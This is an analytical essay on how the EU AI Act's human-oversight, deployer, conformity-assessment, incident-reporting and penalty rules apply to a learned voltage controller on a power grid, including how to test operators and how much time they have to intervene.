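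The provision on automation bias requires only that the operator be enabled "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. An operator can be aware of this tendency and still act no differently, and a provider might argue that a notice on the start screen is enough. The provision singles out systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide, but it also covers a controller that acts by itself, where the more likely mistake is that the operator stops monitoring it.

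Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the law assigns this duty. The duty to enable awareness falls only on the provider, who controls the system's design. Psychologists have traced automation bias partly to design, but also to individual, motivational, organisational and contextual factors, which the deployer largely controls. In a control room, these could include the length of the night shift or how managers treat an operator who stopped the controller for no good reason. Giving deployers a larger share of oversight was discussed during the legislative process, but the final Article 14 does not reflect this.

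The operator must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods "available". As in Article 13, the provider does not have to invent new ones. Correct interpretation is still a demanding standard, because an accurate explanation can mislead. The WHY button may correctly show the low reading as the controller's main reason for raising the voltage, but this will reassure an operator who trusts the sensor even if the reading is wrong.

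An operator can override an advisory system by ignoring its advice, but an automatic controller has to be engineered to allow an override. If the operator lowers a transformer's voltage setting by hand and the controller raises it again a minute later, the override has failed, so the controller must leave manual settings alone until the operator releases them. Article 14 also mentions reversing the output. The operator can restore the transformer's earlier setting but cannot undo damage that high voltage has already done to customers' appliances.

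Finally, the operator must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The safe state is better read as including the condition of the grid. Read literally, the phrase covers only the AI system, so software that shut down correctly while the voltage went out of control would comply, which would defeat the aim of preventing risks to health and safety. The provider cannot ensure a safe state of the grid alone, because that depends on the company's fallback controller and on whether the grid has a safe state to stop in, which is an engineering question.

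The Act requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that one of them makes no sense for its system, such as a manual override on a protective function that acts in hundredths of a second. The provider could also offer less where little is at stake. But the measures have to match the risks, so the same words can require more for a controller that runs a whole district unattended. Proportionality in EU law generally involves weighing a measure's burden against its benefit, so cost may count as well.

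The provider first judges what is proportionate, and an authority may never review that judgement. Article 14 gives no figures to guide either of them, such as a maximum time for a stop to take effect or the number of controllers one person may supervise. However, the proportionality qualifier appears only in Article 14(4). Article 14(1) requires without qualification that people can oversee the system effectively, so a provider should not be able to defend ineffective oversight by showing that each measure is proportionate.

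Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify an identification before a deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification systems, and with exceptions. No similar safeguard applies to critical infrastructure such as a power grid, where a single operator may be the only person overseeing the system at night.

### What the grid company must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the system's instructions for use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An operator who has to wake a manager before stopping the voltage controller arguably lacks that authority. Article 26 does not define support, which could mean an engineer on call or a second person at the desk.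 It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

The company must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. A grid company usually controls its own sensors, but this duty may not cover a drifting one. A low reading from a faulty sensor is still relevant to voltage control, and representativeness is a strange test for a single measurement. The duty does not explicitly include accuracy. A court might interpret the duty to include it, since inaccurate data serve no purpose, but the company could argue that the duty does not extend to calibration unless the instructions for use require it.

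The company must monitor the controller's operation on the basis of the instructions. If the company has reason to think that using the controller as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If there is a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

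An operator's decision to press STOP may halt the system for only ten minutes, but it can produce the evidence that obliges the company to suspend use of the system, possibly for weeks, and to report. An operator who knows this could hesitate, particularly if managers dislike reporting. The company can reduce the problem by promising not to hold a mistaken stop against anyone, though Article 26 does not require such a promise.

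The company must keep the controller's automatic logs, to the extent the company has control of them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a grid, because a problem that appears on sunny spring weekends could recur a year later, after the company has deleted the logs of the first occurrence.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the duty to record and still fail to support oversight. A line such as "02:14 T4 +1" shows that the controller raised a transformer, but not which reading caused the command or whether the operator had any sign that the reading was wrong. An investigator would need the log to link those events, and even a well-structured record would only be evidence of oversight and could not replace it.

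### People outside the control room

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. The assessment must describe how the deployer implements the human oversight measures and what it will do if a risk materialises, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A grid company does not have to prepare this assessment, so Article 27 gives the authority no advance notice of who will oversee the controller.

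Critical infrastructure is also exempt from the individual right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have this right when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank customer who is refused credit may have this right, but a household that loses appliances to high voltage does not, nor does the owner of a solar park that the controller switched off. They may have claims under other laws, but Article 86 does not entitle them to know whether a learned controller was involved.

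Neither article gives a reason for the exception. There is a case for it, because grid controllers seldom make decisions about a named person and a detailed explanation could help an attacker. The case is weaker when a controller cuts off supply to a particular street. Employees are better protected, because Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace.

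### Controllers that act on each other

The next control room receives nothing under Article 13 either, because a provider owes instructions only to its own deployers. This becomes a problem when several controllers share a network. Suppose another company owns a large battery near one of the substations, and the battery has its own learned controller, built by a different firm. The two controllers are not directly connected, but each responds to voltage changes caused by the other.

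A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let e be the gap between the measured voltage and the target. Once a minute, both controllers read e at the same moment. The grid's controller makes a correction of a times the gap, and the battery's controller makes a correction of b times the gap. The gap a minute later is

e′ = (1 − a − b) e.

If a is 1.2 and the battery is off, the grid's controller overshoots slightly and the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each minute. The battery's controller does the same when it runs alone with b at 1.2. When both run, the multiplier is 1 − 2.4, or −1.4, so each minute the voltage swings to the other side of the target and the gap grows by 40 per cent. A gap of one per cent grows past the permitted ten per cent in seven minutes. Limits and delays complicate the behaviour of real controllers, but the example shows how two firms could each test a controller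 honestly, find it stable and still produce an unstable pair.

The operator would see two systems that each react sensibly to the last error. Stopping either would end the swings, but the operator can stop only one, and its instructions need not suggest doing so. The provider of the grid's controller should mention other automatic controllers if it can foresee danger from them. It can give little more than a general warning, because it does not know the battery's rule and has no right to demand it.

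The duties to share information do not fill this gap. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of any AI systems, models or components it uses or integrates. The battery firm supplies nothing to the grid controller's provider, so they need no agreement. The Act's technical documentation must cover, where applicable, how a system interacts with other AI systems, but it is meant for authorities and assessment bodies, and a provider cannot describe a system it does not know about. If the battery's owner is not a critical entity, the Commission's draft would not treat its controller as high-risk. In that case, nobody has to document how the two controllers behave together, although rules on grid connection may limit what the battery can do, and the grid company can ask for more in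 a contract.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines treats modules that work together as a single system. It applies where AI systems form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It also covers interconnected systems that act through linked actions, as long as they serve an intended high-risk purpose together. Horion, whom the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, welcomes the paragraph, saying classification must reflect the "combined impact of the system as deployed".

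The grid and battery controllers probably do not meet paragraph 75's first condition, because nobody configured them as parts of a larger system or gave them a common purpose. Their joint effect is also a voltage, which is a physical result and not an individual decision. Even if an authority treated them as one system, the paragraph applies only "for the purpose of high-risk classification". The pair would be high-risk, but the paragraph does not identify a provider who would have to test it or write its instructions.

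The result would be different if the grid company bought controllers from three firms and ran them under its own coordinating program. The company would then be the provider of the combined system, and would have to document it and give its operators a way to stop it. The gap is therefore widest where the controllers have different owners and no one is responsible for the combined system.

### Must the oversight work?

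The main dispute about Article 14 is whether "effectively" requires oversight that prevents harm or only that a person have the means to try to prevent it.

There is wide agreement that a person's presence alone is insufficient. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, from a human on the loop, who supervises a running process and can intervene. The grid operator is on the loop. A supervisor who can actually monitor the process may protect people better than someone who approves everything without thought, which provides no meaningful oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise interprets Article 14 as requiring the ability to override rather than presence.

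Supporters of the narrower reading, however, can point to the text, which says the system must "enable" people to understand, interpret and stop it. People can be able to do these things without doing them, and a provider does not choose who is on shift and cannot make that person pay attention. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes over-reliance as a failure that the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent".

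Those who expect more can rely on the first two paragraphs, which call for effective oversight aimed at preventing harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to a system's behaviour is not effective enough on its own, the provider must also design for anticipatory oversight. The argument concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, but it could also apply to a grid controller. The controller might show its planned settings for the next hour, or let the operator set limits in advance that it cannot exceed.

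*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more sceptical, criticising Article 14(4) for naively assuming that overseers can follow a system's relevant behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. These assumptions are more reasonable for a voltage controller than for an AI agent. The controller's commands appear as numbers on a screen, and the company can block them at the transformer. But the reasons for a command are still hard to follow, and some effects are irreversible.

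Under the natural reading of Article 14's first paragraph, a system nobody can follow or halt does not comply and should stay off the market. But a provider could cite the phrases "when technically feasible" and "as appropriate and proportionate", and an authority might hesitate to ban a useful controller over such a contested point.

*Regulating AI Agents* also objects that deployers have only minimal obligations to carry out the oversight measures. This is partly right. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so a measure written there becomes a duty. But if the provider has written only that a qualified person must supervise the system, the deployer has very little to carry out.

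The text best supports a reading between the two. The provider must supply a controller that a trained person can oversee in the conditions it is intended for, including a quiet night with one person at the desk, but does not have to guarantee that every operator succeeds. One missed fault would not prove a breach, but if most trained operators missed the same fault in a realistic trial, the provider could hardly claim that people can oversee the controller effectively.

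Compliance with the human-oversight requirements is difficult to show in practice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe methods ranging from checklists to trials with real overseers. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator has heard about over-reliance, but not whether the operator would notice a drifting sensor. In a trial, people would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs and intervened when necessary. Trials take money and expertise, and their results may not apply to another control room or remain valid after a software update. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding a trial where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could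 be considered compliant", and that a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

The European Commission has not yet taken a position in this dispute. In its May 2026 draft, it promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, and said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In August, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list kept by Latvia's central bank, included Commission drafts on classification and on reporting serious incidents, but none on Articles 13 or 14.

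## How compliance would be proved and checked

Before the voltage controller goes into service, its provider has to establish that people can oversee it effectively. For infrastructure, the provider makes that assessment itself. European standards should help somewhat, but the one on human oversight is still a draft.

### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. For the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Providers don't have to follow a standard, but if they do, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove conformity if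 it has doubts.

Suppose a standard let providers choose how quickly a stop control must work, and the controller's provider chose five minutes. An authority that thought this too slow would have to show that the controller breaches Article 14 even though it meets the standard. Without the presumption of conformity, the provider would have to justify the five minutes.

The presumption of conformity begins only when the European Commission publishes a reference to a CEN and CENELEC standard in the EU's Official Journal, after reviewing whether the text reflects the Act. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements matched there.

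CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality-management standard EN 18286 as a framework for governance, life-cycle control, documentation and consistency. The standard deals with how the provider runs its business, so a firm could follow it carefully and still deliver a screen on which few operators would notice a drifting sensor.

### The draft on human oversight

Until early 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), based on documents from January 2026, still describes it that way. JTC 21 has since divided the draft into three parts, and prEN 18229-3 now corresponds to Article 14.

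The stages below come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the German standards body DIN, and a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The last row covers a separate international document, whose dates are in DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
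|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Danish consultation closed 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German consultation closed 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Consultation closed 16 February 2026; still in development in July |

The result of the consultation on part 3 does not seem to have been published by early December. If it is positive, publication of the standard could follow quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote and leaves comments for the next version. Nannini and colleagues count six drafts on this fast track. JTC 21 created part 3 after that decision, so it is unclear whether part 3 qualifies. If it does, a grid company that asked for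 a stricter test in October would have to wait for the second edition.

DIN's public contents list for part 3 is promising. It includes subclauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, and on overload. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has separate subclauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on the transition to a safe state, and on "testing for automation bias". Testing goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of this bias.

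The draft is unlikely to set a number that would suit a grid, such as a maximum time to stop or a minimum detection rate, though a contents list cannot confirm this. The subclause on the reaction timeframe begins on the same page as the next two, and the one on testing for automation bias shares a page with the start of the clause on interpreting outputs, so neither has room for a detailed test procedure. The series also has to cover every kind of high-risk system. The logging part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is expressly not specific to any sector, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the transparency part the same scope. A ten-second limit, for example, would make little sense for software that ranks job applicants. The provider will probably have to work out its own timeframe and document it.

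ISO/IEC 42105 is even less likely to set a pass mark. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), describes it as guidance for all types of organisation. The standard would create no presumption of conformity with the Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopted it and the Commission then accepted it.

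Two other items on Luxembourg's July list could eventually help: a framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285, and a planned report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. The report would presumably cover data centres and networks but not electricity. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), offers practical recommendations that the agency intends as a stopgap until the standards arrive, but following these recommendations creates no presumption of conformity.

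### The provider assesses itself

Under Article 43(2), providers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess compliance themselves, without an outside body, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, including with Articles 13 and 14, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the AI system in use match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

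The 2026 amendments leave this arrangement in place. The European Union replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, on AI in regulated products, and confirmed in a recital that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which outside assessors, called notified bodies, are relevant. The one exception is an infrastructure system that also falls under a product law in Section A of Annex I. Its provider follows the procedure in that law. A burner controller built into a heating plant's gas equipment might therefore go to an outside assessor, while the voltage controller would not.

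The delay in harmonised standards doesn't change who assesses critical infrastructure systems. Article 43 requires a provider of biometric systems to use an outside assessor if it hasn't applied harmonised standards, but it has no such rule for infrastructure. The voltage controller's provider can therefore assess its own compliance with Article 14, using only the article's text.

There are decent arguments for self-assessment. Few outside assessors know much about voltage control, and a provider working closely with a grid company is better placed to find realistic faults. But the provider chooses what to test, decides what counts as passing, and has a product to sell. A grid company that buys its controller can correct for this by asking for the test reports in its tender.

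Registration adds little scrutiny. Most high-risk systems in Annex III go into a public EU database, but infrastructure systems "shall be registered at national level" under Article 49(5) of the 2024 text, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX. The matching recital, as reproduced on the legal site SpringLex, has them registered only at national level. The European Union has amended Articles 43 and 50 but not Article 49.

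Article 49(5) leaves member states to decide whether to publish their national registers of critical-infrastructure systems, although people often describe these registers as secret. Some states may well keep theirs closed, since a list of grid controllers would interest an attacker. The legislators expressly created a secure, non-public section of the EU database only for areas such as policing and migration.

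Providers must register in the EU database any system exempted under Article 6(3), with no exception for infrastructure. The public could therefore find an exempt tool more easily than a high-risk controller. A provider that decides its controller is not a safety component, as many sellers of voltage software could, does not have to register it anywhere. An authority might not learn that such a controller exists until something goes wrong.

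### A stop button or someone who presses it

Only a trial with people can establish whether operators would use the controller's stop function in time, although a checklist can confirm that the function exists. Technical verification has concentrated on the machine rather than its operators. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's obligations into eleven broad requirements and matches each with ways of checking it. It classes methods that examine processes, documents or safeguards as controls, and methods that measure how the system behaves under set conditions as tests. All seven methods it lists for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms that a person can take over at any time, assesses whether people can supervise the system and intervene, and checks that tamper-evident logs exist. Three of the other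 methods concern consent, user preferences and opting out, which hardly apply to a grid that serves a whole district.

Buscemi and colleagues list the tests under robustness, including stress testing and controlled fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break something to see how the system responds. But they class the handover to a human after a failure as a control, so an assessor using their list would inject a sensor fault to test the software, then check on paper that someone could take over. They don't present the list as exhaustive, and having an operator at the screen while the engineers inject the fault would be a small change.

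Langer and colleagues also propose comparing several designs of oversight. A provider could give one group of operators the WHY button, another a display of predicted and measured voltages, and a third an ordinary screen, and see which group catches the most faults. The provider would then know which design to build, whereas a pass or fail on the finished product comes too late to change much. They also point out that checklists can grow without end, since an auditor could add items on skills, working conditions or maximum shift length and still not know whether the oversight works.

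The best legal argument for a trial comes from Article 9, on risk management, which the 2026 amendments did not change. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, to ensure that the systems comply with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, so the Act requires a pass mark but lets the provider set it. A purely technical test of the stop function, which a provider might argue is enough, involves no people and is therefore hard to reconcile with the requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

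### A trial for the voltage controller

The trial would need a simulator that reproduces the control room's screens and alarms, with the real controller running against a simulated grid. The participants should be working operators who have had only the training and instructions the provider gives customers, because the provider's own engineers would do far too well. In February 2026, VDE, the German electrotechnical association, expected the standard to cover competence requirements in the instructions for use, which would help define who is eligible to take part.

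The faults should include some that the controller's designers did not train it on, and at least one disturbance for which the controller is blameless:

| Event | What the operator sees | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor drifts low | Its reading recovers while its neighbours climb | Stop the controller in that district |
| One sensor freezes | A flat line while clouds move every other reading | Stop the controller in that district |
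| A battery's controller reacts to the same voltage | Swings that widen every minute | Stop the grid's controller and call the battery's owner |
| The stop works only in part | Transformers hold, but solar parks keep a harmful setting | Reset the solar parks by hand |
| A power line fails; the controller is healthy | All readings in the area fall together | Leave the controller on |

The last row accounts for an operator who stops the controller at every small fluctuation, which would catch every fault but be useless in practice. The provider therefore needs a limit on unnecessary stops as well as a minimum for successful interventions.

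The test conditions matter as much as the faults. At least one scenario should be a night shift with one person at the desk and nothing happening for hours, and another should be a stormy afternoon with dozens of unrelated alarms. Participants shouldn't know whether their shift contains a fault.

A test run should count as a success only if the operator notices the problem in time, chooses the right response and leaves the grid in a safe state. Grid engineers would have to set the time limit beforehand, based on how fast the voltage rises. Scoring each stage separately can hide a poor overall result. If operators notice 90 per cent of faults in time, choose the right response to 90 per cent of those, and that response leaves the grid safe 95 per cent of the time, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 per cent.

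With an illustrative pass mark of 90 per cent for the whole sequence, 29 runs without a failure would support a claim that the true success rate is above 90 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent when n is 29. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 46 runs, and one that tolerates two needs 61. A pass mark of 99 per cent would need 299 runs without a failure. The provider has to choose its plan in advance, because adding runs after every failure until the figures look right would prove very little.

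Each run needs a different operator, because one who has just dealt with a drifting sensor will be looking for the next. A regional grid company may not employ 29 operators, so the provider might have to recruit from several customers. With eight-hour shifts, 29 runs take 232 simulator hours for a single type of fault. Putting several faults into each shift would take less simulator time, but it would keep the operators unusually alert and make the controller's results look better than they should.

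A fixed percentage is also hard to justify because nobody knows how often operators catch comparable faults today. The provider could instead run the same scenarios with the ordinary transformer controllers and require that operators do no worse with the learned controller. That comparison seems fairer, though it needs a second set of runs, and a larger sample if the difference is small.

The controller is retrained every year, and a trial of last year's values of θ is weak evidence about this year's if the controller now responds differently to the same readings. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A voltage controller that changes once a year, under a version number, is much easier to trace. After each update, the provider could replay the old scenarios without people, and repeat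 the full trial only if the commands or the warning signs on the screen had changed noticeably.

### When a blackout has to be reported

Suppose nobody notices that the sensor is drifting. The voltage climbs until protective equipment disconnects the solar parks and then several lines, and a district loses power for forty minutes. Whether the provider has to report this under the AI Act depends on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the 2026 amendments did not change.

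The definition of a serious incident covers death, injury, serious damage and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether the AI system leads to them directly or indirectly. It also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A forty-minute blackout may be serious, but it is not irreversible, because the grid company has restored power.

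A blackout of a whole country that ends the next morning probably doesn't count as an "irreversible" infrastructure disruption, because the wording ties irreversibility to the disruption itself. On the plain reading, a burnt-out transformer that takes a year to replace could qualify. Someone could argue that "irreversible" refers instead to the consequences, such as spoiled medicines or a ruined production run. The short deadline for reporting infrastructure incidents gives this some support, because legislators who wanted urgent reports presumably meant to cover more than wrecked power stations.

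The incident could still be reportable on other grounds. If a patient dies because a home ventilator loses power, the controller has indirectly led to a death. If the high voltage destroys hundreds of appliances before the lines trip, that could be serious harm to property. The word "indirectly" makes the reporting rule wider than the Commission's draft test for classification, which requires a direct link to physical harm. But the reporting rule applies only if the controller is high-risk.

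The category of incident also determines the reporting deadline. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 gives the provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other serious incidents. These periods start when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Two days is very little time to establish whether a learned controller caused a blackout, so the provider may send an incomplete report first. It may also have to judge within those two days whether the disruption is irreversible.

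The CER Directive covers some of what the AI Act misses. A critical entity must normally notify its authority within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service. Significance depends on factors such as the number of users affected, the duration and the area, and the disruption need not be irreversible. A short blackout would therefore be reportable if it were large enough, but the authority that receives the notice may have no particular interest in the AI system.

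This overlap can also narrow the AI Act's reporting rule. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73(9) limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights. A grid company that built its own controller could argue that the CER Directive imposes such duties. An independent software firm could rarely make that argument, so the rule might require the firm, but not the grid company, to report the same accident with the same controller.

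### Logs, inspections and fines

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the controller in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, a provider might naturally respond to drifting sensors by retraining the controller, which could overwrite the version that failed. The operator can still stop the controller and return to the ordinary one, because this doesn't change the learned parameters θ.

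The logs will then matter a lot. CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging groups the events to record by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, spotting possible substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale and helping the deployer supervise it. For the blackout, an investigator would want the sensor readings, the commands, the version of θ, the alarms on the screen and the time the operator pressed STOP. The alarms and the time of the STOP press would help show whether the operator had a fair chance to intervene.

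Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If they find that a controller presents a risk, they can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the controller. They can order measures even if the controller complies with the Act, so a provider that follows a harmonised standard can still face them.

Faults that operators catch in time belong in post-market monitoring, where the provider collects data on how its system performs in use. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for the monitoring plan and asked it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the infrastructure rules apply. As a result, one provider can count and investigate every use of the stop button, while another can record only hours of operation and complaints.

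Companies are fined for breaching the Act, and an accident alone does not prove a breach. Under the 2024 text of Article 99, a provider that sells a controller in breach of Article 13 or 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a grid company that breaches its duties as a deployer. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

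A medium-sized software firm with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million for supplying a control system that people could not oversee. A grid company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for assigning untrained staff to oversee that system. Late reporting by a provider is not among the breaches subject to the €15 million ceiling, so the penalty depends on national rules.

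## How much time an operator has, and what a safe stop is

A trial of the voltage controller needs a time limit, which engineers have to work out from the behaviour of the network. That limit is the time budget: the time between the first sign of failure and the point after which intervention no longer helps. An operator can stop a failing controller in time only if

detect + diagnose + decide + act + hand over < time budget

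where each word on the left stands for the time that step takes. Acting means pressing STOP and waiting for the command to reach the equipment. Handing over lasts until the fallback controller, a simpler and trusted method, has the network under control. If an operator needs ten minutes to realise that the controller is at fault, cutting the stop command from five seconds to one will hardly help.

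*Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applies the same principle to alarms. Operators need enough time to carry out their response before conditions at the plant get worse.

### Seconds on the grid, hours at the reservoir

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), a frequency tied to the rotation of large generators. When supply falls short of demand, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation and slow down. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which they could supply their full rated power from that energy alone. Rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent drop in frequency releases about 2 per cent of the energy. That is why there is a 2 in the formula for how fast the frequency starts to fall:

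rate of fall = 50 × share of supply lost / (2 × H)

If a grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 10 per cent of its supply, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* requires relays in continental Europe to start disconnecting customers at that point. They disconnect about 5 per cent of national demand at 49 Hz and about 45 per cent by 48 Hz, in at least six steps.

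Without those relays, the frequency would reach 47.5 Hz after four seconds if it fell at a constant rate. *Update of Project Inertia Phase II project*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, counts a frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 Hz, or a change faster than 1 Hz per second, as a blackout. A real fall would slow as generators and batteries responded, but their response is automatic too. No operator could detect and diagnose the fault in four seconds, let alone hand over to another controller.

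A sudden 10 per cent loss is far more likely in a region that has split off from the continental grid than across the whole grid. The time available is also shrinking as solar and wind power replace heavy rotating machines. Energy Storage Europe's *Ensuring System Stability in Europe* (2026), a position paper from the storage industry, which sells a remedy, cites an ENTSO-E recommendation that every member state aim for an inertia constant of at least 2 seconds for half the year by 2035. At 2 seconds, a 10 per cent loss would bring the frequency down to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. An 8 per cent loss would reach the limit of 1 Hz per second, compared with 16 per cent at an inertia constant of 4 seconds. According to ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia* (2025), a region that splits off can survive only if it already has enough inertia in the right places.

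Even automatic protection can be too slow or too weak. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected, and the affected area then lost its two remaining links to the grid. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that the gap between generation and demand was too large for automatic disconnection of customers to stop the fall in frequency, and the area collapsed immediately. By the formula above, an isolated area with an inertia constant of 4 that had lost half its supply would fall from 49 to 47.5 Hz in about half a second.

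The operator has more time with the voltage controller, at least at first. Suppose the drifting sensor causes the controller to raise the voltage by 1.5 percentage points every three minutes, starting from 4 per cent above nominal. The fourth command, nine minutes after the first, takes the voltage to the 10 per cent limit. An operator who notices after four minutes, spends three ruling out a real disturbance and one deciding what to do has a minute left to stop the controller and hand over. If the voltage keeps rising until solar parks disconnect, as generators did in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the problem can become one of frequency, with only seconds to respond.

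An operator typically has minutes to respond to a traffic-signal fault. If a learned controller gives one road too little green time, so that 15 cars arrive each minute and only 10 leave, the queue grows by five cars a minute. A road with room for 40 cars fills in eight minutes, and the queue then blocks the junction behind it. But if the signals give conflicting traffic a green light at the same time, two cars can collide within seconds, and only an automatic monitor can act fast enough to prevent that.

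An operator may have hours to respond to a fault at a reservoir. If a pump controller lets a full 5,000 m³ reservoir lose a net 500 m³ an hour, the water lasts ten hours. But an operator who relies on a low-level alarm set at 1,500 m³ has only three hours left when it sounds, and a level sensor stuck at a higher reading would never trigger it. At the same waterworks, closing a valve too fast can send a damaging pressure surge through a pipe within seconds. Each fault therefore needs its own estimate of how long the operator has to respond, because a single figure for the whole controller would be misleading.

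These cases suggest roughly when a person can be relied on to stop a system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, thought that operators could shut a process down by hand if it would tolerate a delay of several minutes while they diagnosed the problem. Where failure comes within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. For failures between these two speeds, well-practised manual responses might give operators some extra time.

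Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, similarly leave millisecond grid balancing to automation, assign humans to supervise steady operation, and require human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service. They accept full automation of a task only if the design and its safeguards ensure safety. That condition matters because slow human reactions are a good reason to automate protection, but not to use a learned controller when an ordinary relay would do.

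### A grid has no harmless off position

Article 14 requires a stop procedure that lets the system halt in a safe state. A circular saw is safe once its blade stops, but a power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and switching it off causes the outage the operator is trying to prevent. The safe state for a grid controller is therefore one in which the grid can keep running without the controller.

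Freezing the last settings may be safe for a while, but settings that suit a cloudy morning can be wrong an hour later, when the sun comes out and solar parks start to export power.

Removing a controller also disturbs the grid. Suppose the learned controller is using the solar parks to hold the voltage at 8 per cent above nominal, and it would otherwise be 12 per cent above. If the fallback controller returns the parks to neutral, the voltage jumps out of its permitted band. Engineers can reduce the jump by starting the fallback from the current settings and changing them gradually, but they have to build and test this in advance.

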